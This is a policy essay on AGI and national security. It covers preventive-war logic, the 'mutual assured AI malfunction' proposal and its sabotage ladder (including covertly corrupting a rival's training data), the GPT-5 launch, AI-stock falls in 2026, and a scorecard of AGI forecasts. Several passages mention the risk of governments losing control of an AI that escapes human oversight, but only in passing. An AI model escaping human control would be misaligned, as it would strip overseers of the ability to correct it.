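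The overlap is smaller once the chips exist, because a chip that is training a new model can't run an existing one at the same time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He said the whole industry was short of computing power, and he wanted the Pentagon to use models no larger than each job requires. This shortage may be the best evidence for a trade-off. If labs buy chips to train ever larger models, the Pentagon and other buyers may have to pay more or wait longer. Higher prices also encourage companies to build more chip factories, but those take years to build.

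The two goals can also require different kinds of data centers. Webster expects people who are racing for AGI to want enormous campuses for training, and people who care most about adoption to want smaller data centers near users.

Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, makes the most useful argument for combining the two goals. In an early 2025 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he took seriously the possibility that AGI was a few years away, but he mostly wanted the Pentagon to buy physical things. He argued that if AGI made intelligence abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and networks. An AGI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test the materials, retool a production line and learn how the missile performed in combat.

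Lavelle therefore recommends factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap weapons that don't have to last long. He would build up drone production capacity while the software is still imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. He also wants every aircraft, submarine and infantry patrol to be able to send all its data to the United States within seconds, because an AI with old information would solve the wrong problems.

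Most of this would be useful even if AGI never came. It also fits Weisiger's view that factory output would limit what an AGI could do in war. Flexible factories are a safer investment than a large stockpile, since Ukraine's experience suggests that a drone bought in 2026 could be obsolete before better software arrives.

But people who worry about AGI want more than hardware. More factories would not stop China from stealing a model, or give officials a plan in case they lost control of one.

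### Competition for attention

Those preparations need relatively little money, but they can take scarce staff away from other work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Pentagon assigned 50 specialists to plan for AGI, at $300,000 each per year. That would cost $15 million a year, or about one two-thousandth of the AI Arsenal request. But if only 200 people at the Pentagon understood frontier models well enough to do the job, the planning would occupy a quarter of them.

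Most of Horowitz and Kahn's evidence for Washington's fixation on AGI concerns attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away. Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Such statements take almost nothing from the budget, but time in hearings and on a defense secretary's schedule is limited.

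Nobody seems to have measured whether talk about AGI has displaced work on adoption. The growth of GenAI.mil suggests it hasn't done so on a large scale, though adoption might have gone better with more attention to training and checks. Attention to AGI could help adoption by making officials take AI in general more seriously.

Preparing for AGI and using today's AI probably compete most for experts who can test models. Someone who can judge whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack could also help check whether it reads ships' manifests correctly. Hiring more of these experts would help with both, but the government has to compete for them with labs that pay far more.

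## Whether belief in imminent AGI makes war more likely

Belief in imminent AGI could make war more likely, which is a greater harm than distracting officials from useful software. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may consider attacking while it still can. Weisiger expects military AI to be politically destabilizing only if leaders believe claims that its effects will be larger and more immediate than he thinks likely. If he is right, those claims are dangerous whether or not anyone can build AGI.

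### The logic of preventive war

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why a state that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war instead of making a deal with its rising rival. The rival can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong.

A simple model shows what a leader would have to believe. Suppose a state values its position at *p*, on a scale from 0 for complete subjection to 1 for complete dominance. Its leader thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival will get AGI, which would cut that value to *r*. If the state waits, it can expect (1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*, which equals *p* − *q*(*p* − *r*). If it attacks and ends the rival's program, it keeps *p* but pays the cost of war, *c*. Attacking therefore looks better than waiting when

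*q*(*p* − *r*) > *c*.

The numbers below are invented, and *p* is 0.5 throughout.

| What the leader believes | *r* | *c* | Attacking looks better if *q* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| The rival's AGI would mean complete subjection | 0 | 0.2 | 40% |
| The rival's AGI would bring a limited advantage | 0.3 | 0.2 | Never |
| An attack would carry a 4% risk of nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.4 | Never |
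| A covert cyberattack would be enough | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |

The skeptics argue that *q* and *r* are beliefs. Nobody can observe them, and the leader makes the same decision whether they are accurate or badly wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because its leaders feared weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Persuading a leader that AGI is two years away and will decide everything raises *q* and lowers *r*, and both changes make an attack look better.

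The model assumes that an attack works. If the attack had a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's program, the threshold in the starting case would rise from 50 to 100 percent. An attack that only delayed the program would be worth even less, since the rival could rebuild and would have a new reason to want AGI.

### What nuclear weapons change

For the fourth row, suppose that the state would lose 5 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of its present position, because the war would destroy cities as well as influence. A 4 percent chance of nuclear retaliation then adds 0.2 to *c*, and attacking leaves the state worse off than not attacking, even if the leader is certain that the rival will get AGI. The risk of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight over AI.

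In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon, like Weisiger, argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of retaliation. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed at once, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. A state that feared losing its missiles could also hide small nuclear bombs in its rival's territory, perhaps by smuggling them in with drugs. If he is right, nuclear weapons raise *r* as well as *c*, because a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would still be very hard to invade. He points to North Korea, which is secure against invasion by countries with much larger economies.

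The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, they would think their own deterrent would soon stop working, and they might consider being subjected to an American superintelligence as bad as nuclear war. They would then count losing the race as a loss of 5 instead of 0.4. Even with the 4 percent risk of nuclear retaliation, attacking would look better once *q* passed 8 percent. Nuclear weapons therefore strongly deter only leaders who think losing the race would be much better than a nuclear war.

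### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. On this view, the United States might be more likely to start a war if it won the race than China would be if it were losing. One possible reason, based on the model, is that a state with AGI might expect to win with smaller losses. If *c* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold in the starting case would fall from 50 to 25 percent.

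Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes RAND research finding that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable lead for whoever gets AGI first. The odds fall if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a lagging country has time to catch up. They also depend on how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Leaders who believed Ding's account of slow diffusion would therefore have less reason to attack.

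There is a little evidence on how such beliefs affect people's advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This supports the skeptics, although a more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice.

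Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. But he warns against assuming that China wants to stop American AI. Its leaders might be content to let the United States get to AGI first, then steal the research and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private lab had built. An attack on American labs would then be counterproductive.

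RAND notes that uncertainty about how large or near the danger is might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which each side guesses at the other's progress, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote for the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages labs and governments to cut corners.

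### Deterring AGI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares data for AI companies and works for the Pentagon. The three argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a superintelligence would threaten other countries whether or not its owner kept control of it. Other states would sabotage any attempt before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

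They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy those sites.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

They hope states would limit themselves to less escalatory actions. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a saboteur could do a lot of damage without an obvious attack.

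Hendrycks and his coauthors think this situation already exists but has to be maintained. They propose that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Finally, they propose that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972.

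The paper warns that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and would provoke China. Schmidt's own think tank recommended several crash programs for AGI at about the same time.

In the model, the threat of sabotage is believable when *c* is only 0.02, because an attack then looks worthwhile at a 5 percent chance of rival AGI. But leaders might then also attack on very thin evidence, and the victim may not treat the sabotage as minor. If the attacker expected retaliation that raised *c* back to 0.2, the threshold would return to 50 percent and much of the deterrent effect would disappear.

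A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a full-scale attack isn't credible. The researcher adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

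The last two objections look stronger after METR's study of Anthropic, which left the size of the company's speedup quite uncertain even though METR had inside access. A Chinese intelligence agency would presumably know less, but under MAIM it would have to judge whether that speedup was the start of a bid for superintelligence. The objection about targets is weaker, because an attacker might only need to disrupt a few of the largest training sites, and could start by hacking them.

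*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires both sides to have good enough intelligence on each other's work and be able to sabotage it. If only one side could do this, it could race while holding the other back. IAPS thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the move to superintelligence took months or years, but a breakthrough in algorithms could take it by surprise.

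In the research that Clark quotes, RAND's researchers recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers rather than exposed ones, so that an attacker would gain little by hitting a few. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is designed to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first.

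Hendrycks and colleagues reply that even rumors of hardening could convince a rival that a bid for dominance is coming. They also estimate that underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Those are good reasons not to put every data center underground, but weaker reasons not to spread computing across more sites. Resilience seems the better option because it can make an attack less attractive even to a leader who has misjudged how close the rival is, whereas MAIM depends on leaders judging this correctly.

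### Opponents of the race who take AGI seriously

Hendrycks and his coauthors fear a race in large part because they think superintelligence might be powerful enough to justify sabotage, so they are not skeptics. Several other authors oppose racing for similar reasons, and skeptics can easily mistake them for allies.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any rival, and that governments know this. They conclude that a state racing to build it would give its rivals good reason to attack before it finished. The state could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they could win the race, in which case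 the state might lose.

The disagreement between supporters and opponents of racing to AGI can be modeled as a game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the supporters' version. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up worse off than if neither had.

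Both papers reject this version, because even a country that races alone risks a preventive war and losing control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a superintelligence might also use it to end democracy at home. Suppose these dangers cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country that trusted its rival to hold back would then prefer to hold back too, because mutual restraint scores 3. It would still race if it expected the rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and propose an agreement that each side can verify.

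The argument depends mostly on the change from 4 to 2.5, which leaders may not accept. A president who thinks that his engineers can control superintelligence and that China won't attack still sees a prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the dangers of being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are cautious about predicting war because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also worry that a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which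 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into war. Since AI is harder to count than missiles, both sides might go into such a war expecting to win.

Weisiger, one of the skeptics, would reduce the danger by convincing leaders that AGI would bring only a limited advantage. Rendall and his coauthors instead want leaders to worry more about losing control of it, and they criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. Both sides can use the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing toward superintelligence invites attack if it would be decisive, and that there is much less reason to race if it wouldn't be. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this argument doesn't rule out a government seeking a general lead in technology.

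### How shared belief can produce restraint

Belief that AGI is powerful can also make governments more careful, especially if they think it could hurt its owner. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and began to limit nuclear testing because both feared nuclear war. In the game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the two sides may likewise have reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading when the models include accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

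The talks between the United States and China in 2026 are some evidence for this. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

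These talks at least show that American and Chinese leaders can discuss limits while their companies compete to build more powerful AI. They are weaker evidence that belief in AGI produced the restraint. A skeptic would also want people involved in military decisions, and an incident channel could help with mistakes by ordinary chatbots, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public accounts also did not mention the measures that opponents of racing mainly want, which are limits on training more capable models and a means of checking compliance.

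### The cost of being wrong

Even if belief in imminent AGI makes war more likely, the belief could be true. If an official has good evidence that a rival is close to AGI, ignoring it would not remove the danger. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI might become, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared. He notes that most people would consider it crazy not to inform leaders.

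RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers have often seen the trends behind a crisis but failed to plan for its hardest version, and then had to scramble. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war, but may also underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes human control.

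Disbelief might not prevent war for long. Suppose a government puts *q* at 2 percent for years and makes no plans, and then a demonstration by a rival's lab raises its estimate to 60 percent within a week. In the starting case, that estimate is past the threshold for attack, and the government has no incident channel, no way to verify the rival's claims and little idea of what AGI would do. A government that had put *q* at 20 percent all along would have had reason to prepare, and might react more calmly to the same news.

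This is a good argument against ignoring AGI, but few of the skeptics recommend that. Weisiger and Fearon mainly dispute how much a country would lose if its rival got AGI first. A government can accept their view of *r* and still prepare for a high *q*, by protecting its data centers and keeping its nuclear forces able to survive an attack. It has less control over what its rivals believe. American officials who privately doubt that AGI would be decisive may still alarm Beijing if they keep saying in public that the race is winner-take-all.

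## The GPT-5 launch and the AI bubble debate

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many users. Just afterward, two White House advisers said publicly that the people who feared imminent AGI had been wrong, and skeptics in security policy were soon citing the model too. In the debate that followed, people confused whether GPT-5 was a letdown with whether AI progress had slowed and whether investors would make money.

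### What OpenAI promised and what it released

Sam Altman had raised expectations for months. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", according to Fortune China (2025). In July he said the company had found something that would "reshape the course of human history", and the day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Fortune (2025) reported that he told journalists using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic".

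In *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025), he says that GPT-5 is not AGI, partly because it cannot learn continuously, but calls it "a significant step along the path to AGI". Albergotti also mentions a pre-launch report in The Information that GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement over earlier models than GPT-4 had been.

Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making basic mistakes, such as mislabeling a map of the United States. The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found GPT-5 cheap and fast but consistently mid-tier on tasks from scientific research to customer service. GPT-5 also failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning (Wildeford, *GPT-5*).

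Some of the trouble was with the product more than the model. ChatGPT now used a router to choose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question, and Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reports that the router was broken at first. Users also disliked the tight usage limits and the new personality. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things", and the company brought back an older model, GPT-4o. GPT-5 fell short of the expectations Altman had set.

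### Whether progress had slowed

Transformer attributes much of the disappointment to the name. OpenAI had led people to expect a much bigger model with each new whole number, but GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI might previously have called something like GPT-4.5. OpenAI had also released several strong models since GPT-4, so users were comparing GPT-5 with models that were only a few months old.

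The research group Epoch AI made the longer comparison, using METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete half the time. GPT-5 could handle tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could, a smaller gain than the 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the smaller gain also took less time, 29 months rather than about 33. Task length therefore doubled slightly faster than every seven months in both periods, which matches the trend METR had found since 2019.

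The measure relies on automatic scoring, which may overstate how useful the models are. METR published research that same month showing that AI agents often wrote working code that needed cleanup before anyone could use it. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 was 25 times as useful as GPT-4, but a weaker reason to think that progress had slowed, because the same problem presumably affected the scores of earlier models.

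One forecaster, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, did become more skeptical. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. The estimate for 2033 fell only from 50 to 45 percent. The researcher thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but had considered a much larger jump quite possible, and it hadn't come. A model that is on trend can therefore be evidence against the shortest timelines, if those timelines require progress to speed up.

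The skeptics were also partly right about scaling. Gary Marcus argued in The New York Times that GPT-5 showed that making models bigger had "lost steam". Even Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a long rebuttal of Marcus, agrees that size alone was bringing less improvement for its cost. But the labs had found other ways to improve their models, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a later analysis, found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

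### How skeptics used the launch

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted two days after the launch that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces more of his reasoning. He argued that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other, whereas people who feared a rapid takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind. He acknowledged that AI was making strong progress and that the situation could change.

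Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. This is little evidence about the timing claim, because several companies can improve quickly at once. It is better evidence for the decisiveness claim, because if American companies can't keep a lead over each other, they may also struggle to keep one over China.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within a year, but not if it meant within several years. A government preparing for AGI also needs to know whether it could arrive within several years, and one product launch could not settle that question.

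On August 19, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu published *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* in The New York Times. They wrote that AI had made extraordinary leaps since ChatGPT, but that science had "yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans". They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on that goal was alienating the public and leading companies to neglect useful applications of existing AI. The United States could then fall behind China, which they thought was much more focused on using the technology it had. This is the priority claim, and it would hold even if GPT-5 had been a great success, as long as AGI was still some years away.

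Henry Farrell noted in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, how much Schmidt's emphasis had changed. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article from a few months earlier in which Schmidt expected AI as good as the world's top scientists "likely by the end of the decade". In July, Schmidt was still discussing how to get enough electricity for superintelligence (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). But he had opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in March, well before GPT-5, so the change was mostly about timing.

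In September, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that GPT-5 looked "more like a normal advancement than a transformative breakthrough". They cited Schmidt's new position and Altman's remark in August that AGI was "not a useful concept" as signs that believers were losing confidence. Altman's remark is hard to interpret. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Fortune that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and compared him to a cocaine dealer who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Altman may simply have agreed with the skeptics that the term is too vague.

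### Whether the launch changed anyone's mind

Most of the people who cited GPT-5 had doubted imminent AGI before its launch. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment questioned claims about superintelligence in 2023. The White House released its action plan on July 23, 2025, two weeks before the launch, and left out the term AGI. CNAS praised the omission on July 30.

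Heikkilä and colleagues suggest that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to affect policy, and mention Trump's August deal to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had announced in July that the government would allow those sales. In *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, Mowshowitz points out that the administration was already pursuing market share for American chips before GPT-5 came out, and calls the launch "the latest talking point". His title refers to January 2025, when a good but unexceptional model from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that China had caught up, and he feared that Washington was now making the opposite mistake.

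Some people did change their minds. Schmidt became less confident about timing, though outsiders can't tell how much GPT-5 influenced him, and the Redwood researcher changed a numerical forecast. A commentator wrote a Bloomberg Government piece titled *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. Officials may also have changed their views privately. But the launch seems mainly to have given existing doubters an occasion to speak and a larger audience. Official interest in AGI continued, and four months after the launch Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its planning committee.

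Claims of an AI slowdown continued after the evidence no longer supported them. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* said that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and used this to defend looser controls on chip exports to China. It argued that a chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was close and required the best American chips, but that otherwise strict controls would mostly hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

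The concern about Chinese chipmakers is reasonable with or without a slowdown. But a skeptic who is sure AGI is far away could still support strict controls. If the contest depends on how widely each country uses AI, as the marathoners believe, China needs chips to run today's models in its factories and armed forces as well as to train new ones.

### The bubble argument

People who call AI a bubble argue that companies are spending far more on data centers than customers will ever pay them back. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the investor Harris Kupperman that AI companies charging Netflix's prices would need 3.69 billion customers to make a standard profit on that spending. Netflix takes in about $130 a year per subscriber, so this implies revenue of about $480 billion a year. AI companies would need far fewer customers to reach that revenue, because they can charge businesses much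 more than Netflix charges a household.

Another part of the bubble argument is that expectations can collapse quickly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of powerful AI, told the Financial Times that investors could "all run for the exits as fast as they can", as they had when AI disappointed them in the 1980s. That August, Altman himself compared the boom to the dot-com bubble. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) quotes him as saying that in bubbles "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth".

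Investors held on to AI stocks in August 2025. Nvidia's shares stayed close to their record, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, rose more than 50 percent in a month. Heikkilä and colleagues attributed this to investors caring more about ChatGPT's growth than about the prospect of imminent AGI. If they were right, GPT-5 could disappoint people who hoped for AGI without disappointing shareholders.

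In the national security version of the argument, a crash would harm the United States more than losing the race to AGI. Skeptics have more often suggested parts of this comparison than defended all of it. Lindsay worries about a financial crash. Farrell, drawing on Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, fears that China is building physical technologies such as renewable energy while America is preoccupied with virtual ones. He writes that America "could find itself in real trouble" if AGI turned out to be a bust and the government had also held back renewables.

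The damage from an AI crash would depend heavily on who had borrowed the money. The Nasdaq lost 78 percent of its value after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but the recession that followed was mild, and the fiber-optic cables that bankrupt companies had laid were still useful. The 2008 crash did far more damage because banks were deeply in debt and had lent heavily against housing. An AI crash that mostly hit shareholders might help the Pentagon, which is short of computing power, by making data centers cheaper. A crash that spread to lenders could reduce tax revenue and defense budgets for years. Either kind could also reduce the private research that gives the Pentagon its best models.

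Whether a crash would be worse than losing the race depends on how decisive the winner's advantage would be. Hardly any recession could be as bad as losing if Aschenbrenner is right that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, but a severe crash could easily be worse if Weisiger is right that the advantage would be limited. Someone who uses the bubble argument to show that the race isn't worth running is therefore assuming much of what they are trying to prove.

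### The market falls of 2026

AI shares fell sharply in late 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Two days earlier, voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on data centers. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow construction, and that analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the American data center capacity expected in 2028. Investors also worried about debt. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record high.

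The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, fell more than 4 percent on November 25, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Another drop followed on December 4, when Nvidia lost almost 8 percent after delaying a quarterly filing because of serious weaknesses in its internal controls. National Business Daily's *US AI Stocks Sold Off Again* (2026, in Chinese) also attributes the drop to reports that OpenAI was missing its sales targets. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its internal forecast. This was partly because customers were unenthusiastic about its newest model, GPT-6.2.

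None of these causes involved a discovery that AI had stopped improving. On November 5, the day of the crash, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's revenue had roughly quadrupled from $12 billion a year since it launched GPT-5. But investors had expected even more, and a company growing very fast can still be worth less than they paid for it.

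Investors were still backing some AI companies. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent on December 4 to a record high. The Nasdaq Composite closed that day at 24,187, about 14 percent above its level on the day GPT-5 came out. Anyone who sold in August 2025 because GPT-5 looked like the end of the boom would have missed that gain, though the market could still fall much further.

Share prices reflect what investors expect particular companies to earn, and those earnings can disappoint even if AI is improving quickly. Competitors may cut prices, voters may block data centers, or a company may build too many of them. Both sides have still been tempted to use share prices as evidence about AGI. Mowshowitz answered Marcus in 2025 partly by pointing out that AI stocks had not fallen after GPT-5's launch. By that reasoning, the falls of 2026 would support Marcus, even though the models were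 by then much better.

A long slump could still delay AGI by cutting off the money for new chips and data centers. In that case, skeptics might be right about timing because investors lost patience, even if the technology could have gone further.

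## How the skeptics' predictions compare with AI progress

Share prices are a poor test of whether AGI is near, but several skeptics made claims that can be checked against AI's progress. By December 2026, those who had said progress was stalling were clearly wrong, while those who had expected businesses to adopt AI slowly had been mostly right so far. Almost all the dates that skeptics and believers had given for AGI were still in the future.

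### The 2023 House hearing

In July 2023 a House Armed Services subcommittee questioned three witnesses about how the Pentagon should use AI. Representative Ro Khanna said that Elon Musk had told the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, that AGI was five to six years away. Khanna was surprised and asked the witnesses for their estimates. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called AGI within five years "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, agreed, saying it was "obviously not five years", according to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*.

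Both witnesses were more careful than those phrases suggest. Kitchen expected "increasingly agile and capable foundation models", which describes the next three years well. Mahmoudian said the field was heading toward AGI, because models could already do some tasks they hadn't been trained to do. The third witness, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, gave no date and called the subject a "distraction" from applying existing AI.

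Mahmoudian's deadline is July 2028. She and Musk could both be right if AGI arrives between then and the middle of 2029. But her use of "obviously" now looks overconfident, because with 19 months left, some well-informed forecasters thought AGI would probably arrive by her deadline.

### The scorecard

This section applies the same rules to skeptics and believers. Each claim is tested against what the speaker's words imply, and a claim about a date stays open until that date passes, however likely it looks. Where the speaker didn't define AGI, the test is a system that can do nearly any computer-based job as well as the professionals who do it. The looser wording in CNAS's December 2025 commentary would change the results, because AGI probably already exists under that wording. Mahmoudian would then be wrong, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who spoke of "one to three years" in September 2024,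 would be right.

The believers include Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

| Claim | Speaker | Date | Test | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is "obviously not five years" away | Mahmoudian | July 2023 | No AGI by July 2028 | Open |
| AGI is five to six years away | Musk | By July 2023 | AGI by mid-2029 | Open |
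| AI will be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 | Musk | April 2024 | Such an AI by then | Wrong |
| AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027 | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Such an AI by the end of 2027 | Open |
| AGI is "one to three years" away | Blumenthal | September 2024 | AGI by September 2027 | Open |
| AGI will arrive within Trump's term | Altman | January 2025 | AGI by January 2029 | Open |
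| AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic | March 2025 | Such an AI by early 2027 | Open, not yet met in most fields |
| 2027 is the likeliest year for AGI | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI in 2027 | Open |
| Models keep many of their 2022 weaknesses | Horowitz and Kahn | September 2025 | Check each weakness | Mixed |
| Superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent | Horowitz and Kahn | September 2025 | None within about a year | Right |
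| The chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is "approximately zero" | Lindsay | November 2025 | No AGI, by his definition, in those years | Open |
| AGI would not leave an enemy defenseless against cyberattack | Weisiger | November 2025 | An attack on a whole country's protected systems | Untested |
| AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" | Brookings | February 2026 | Little further progress | Wrong |

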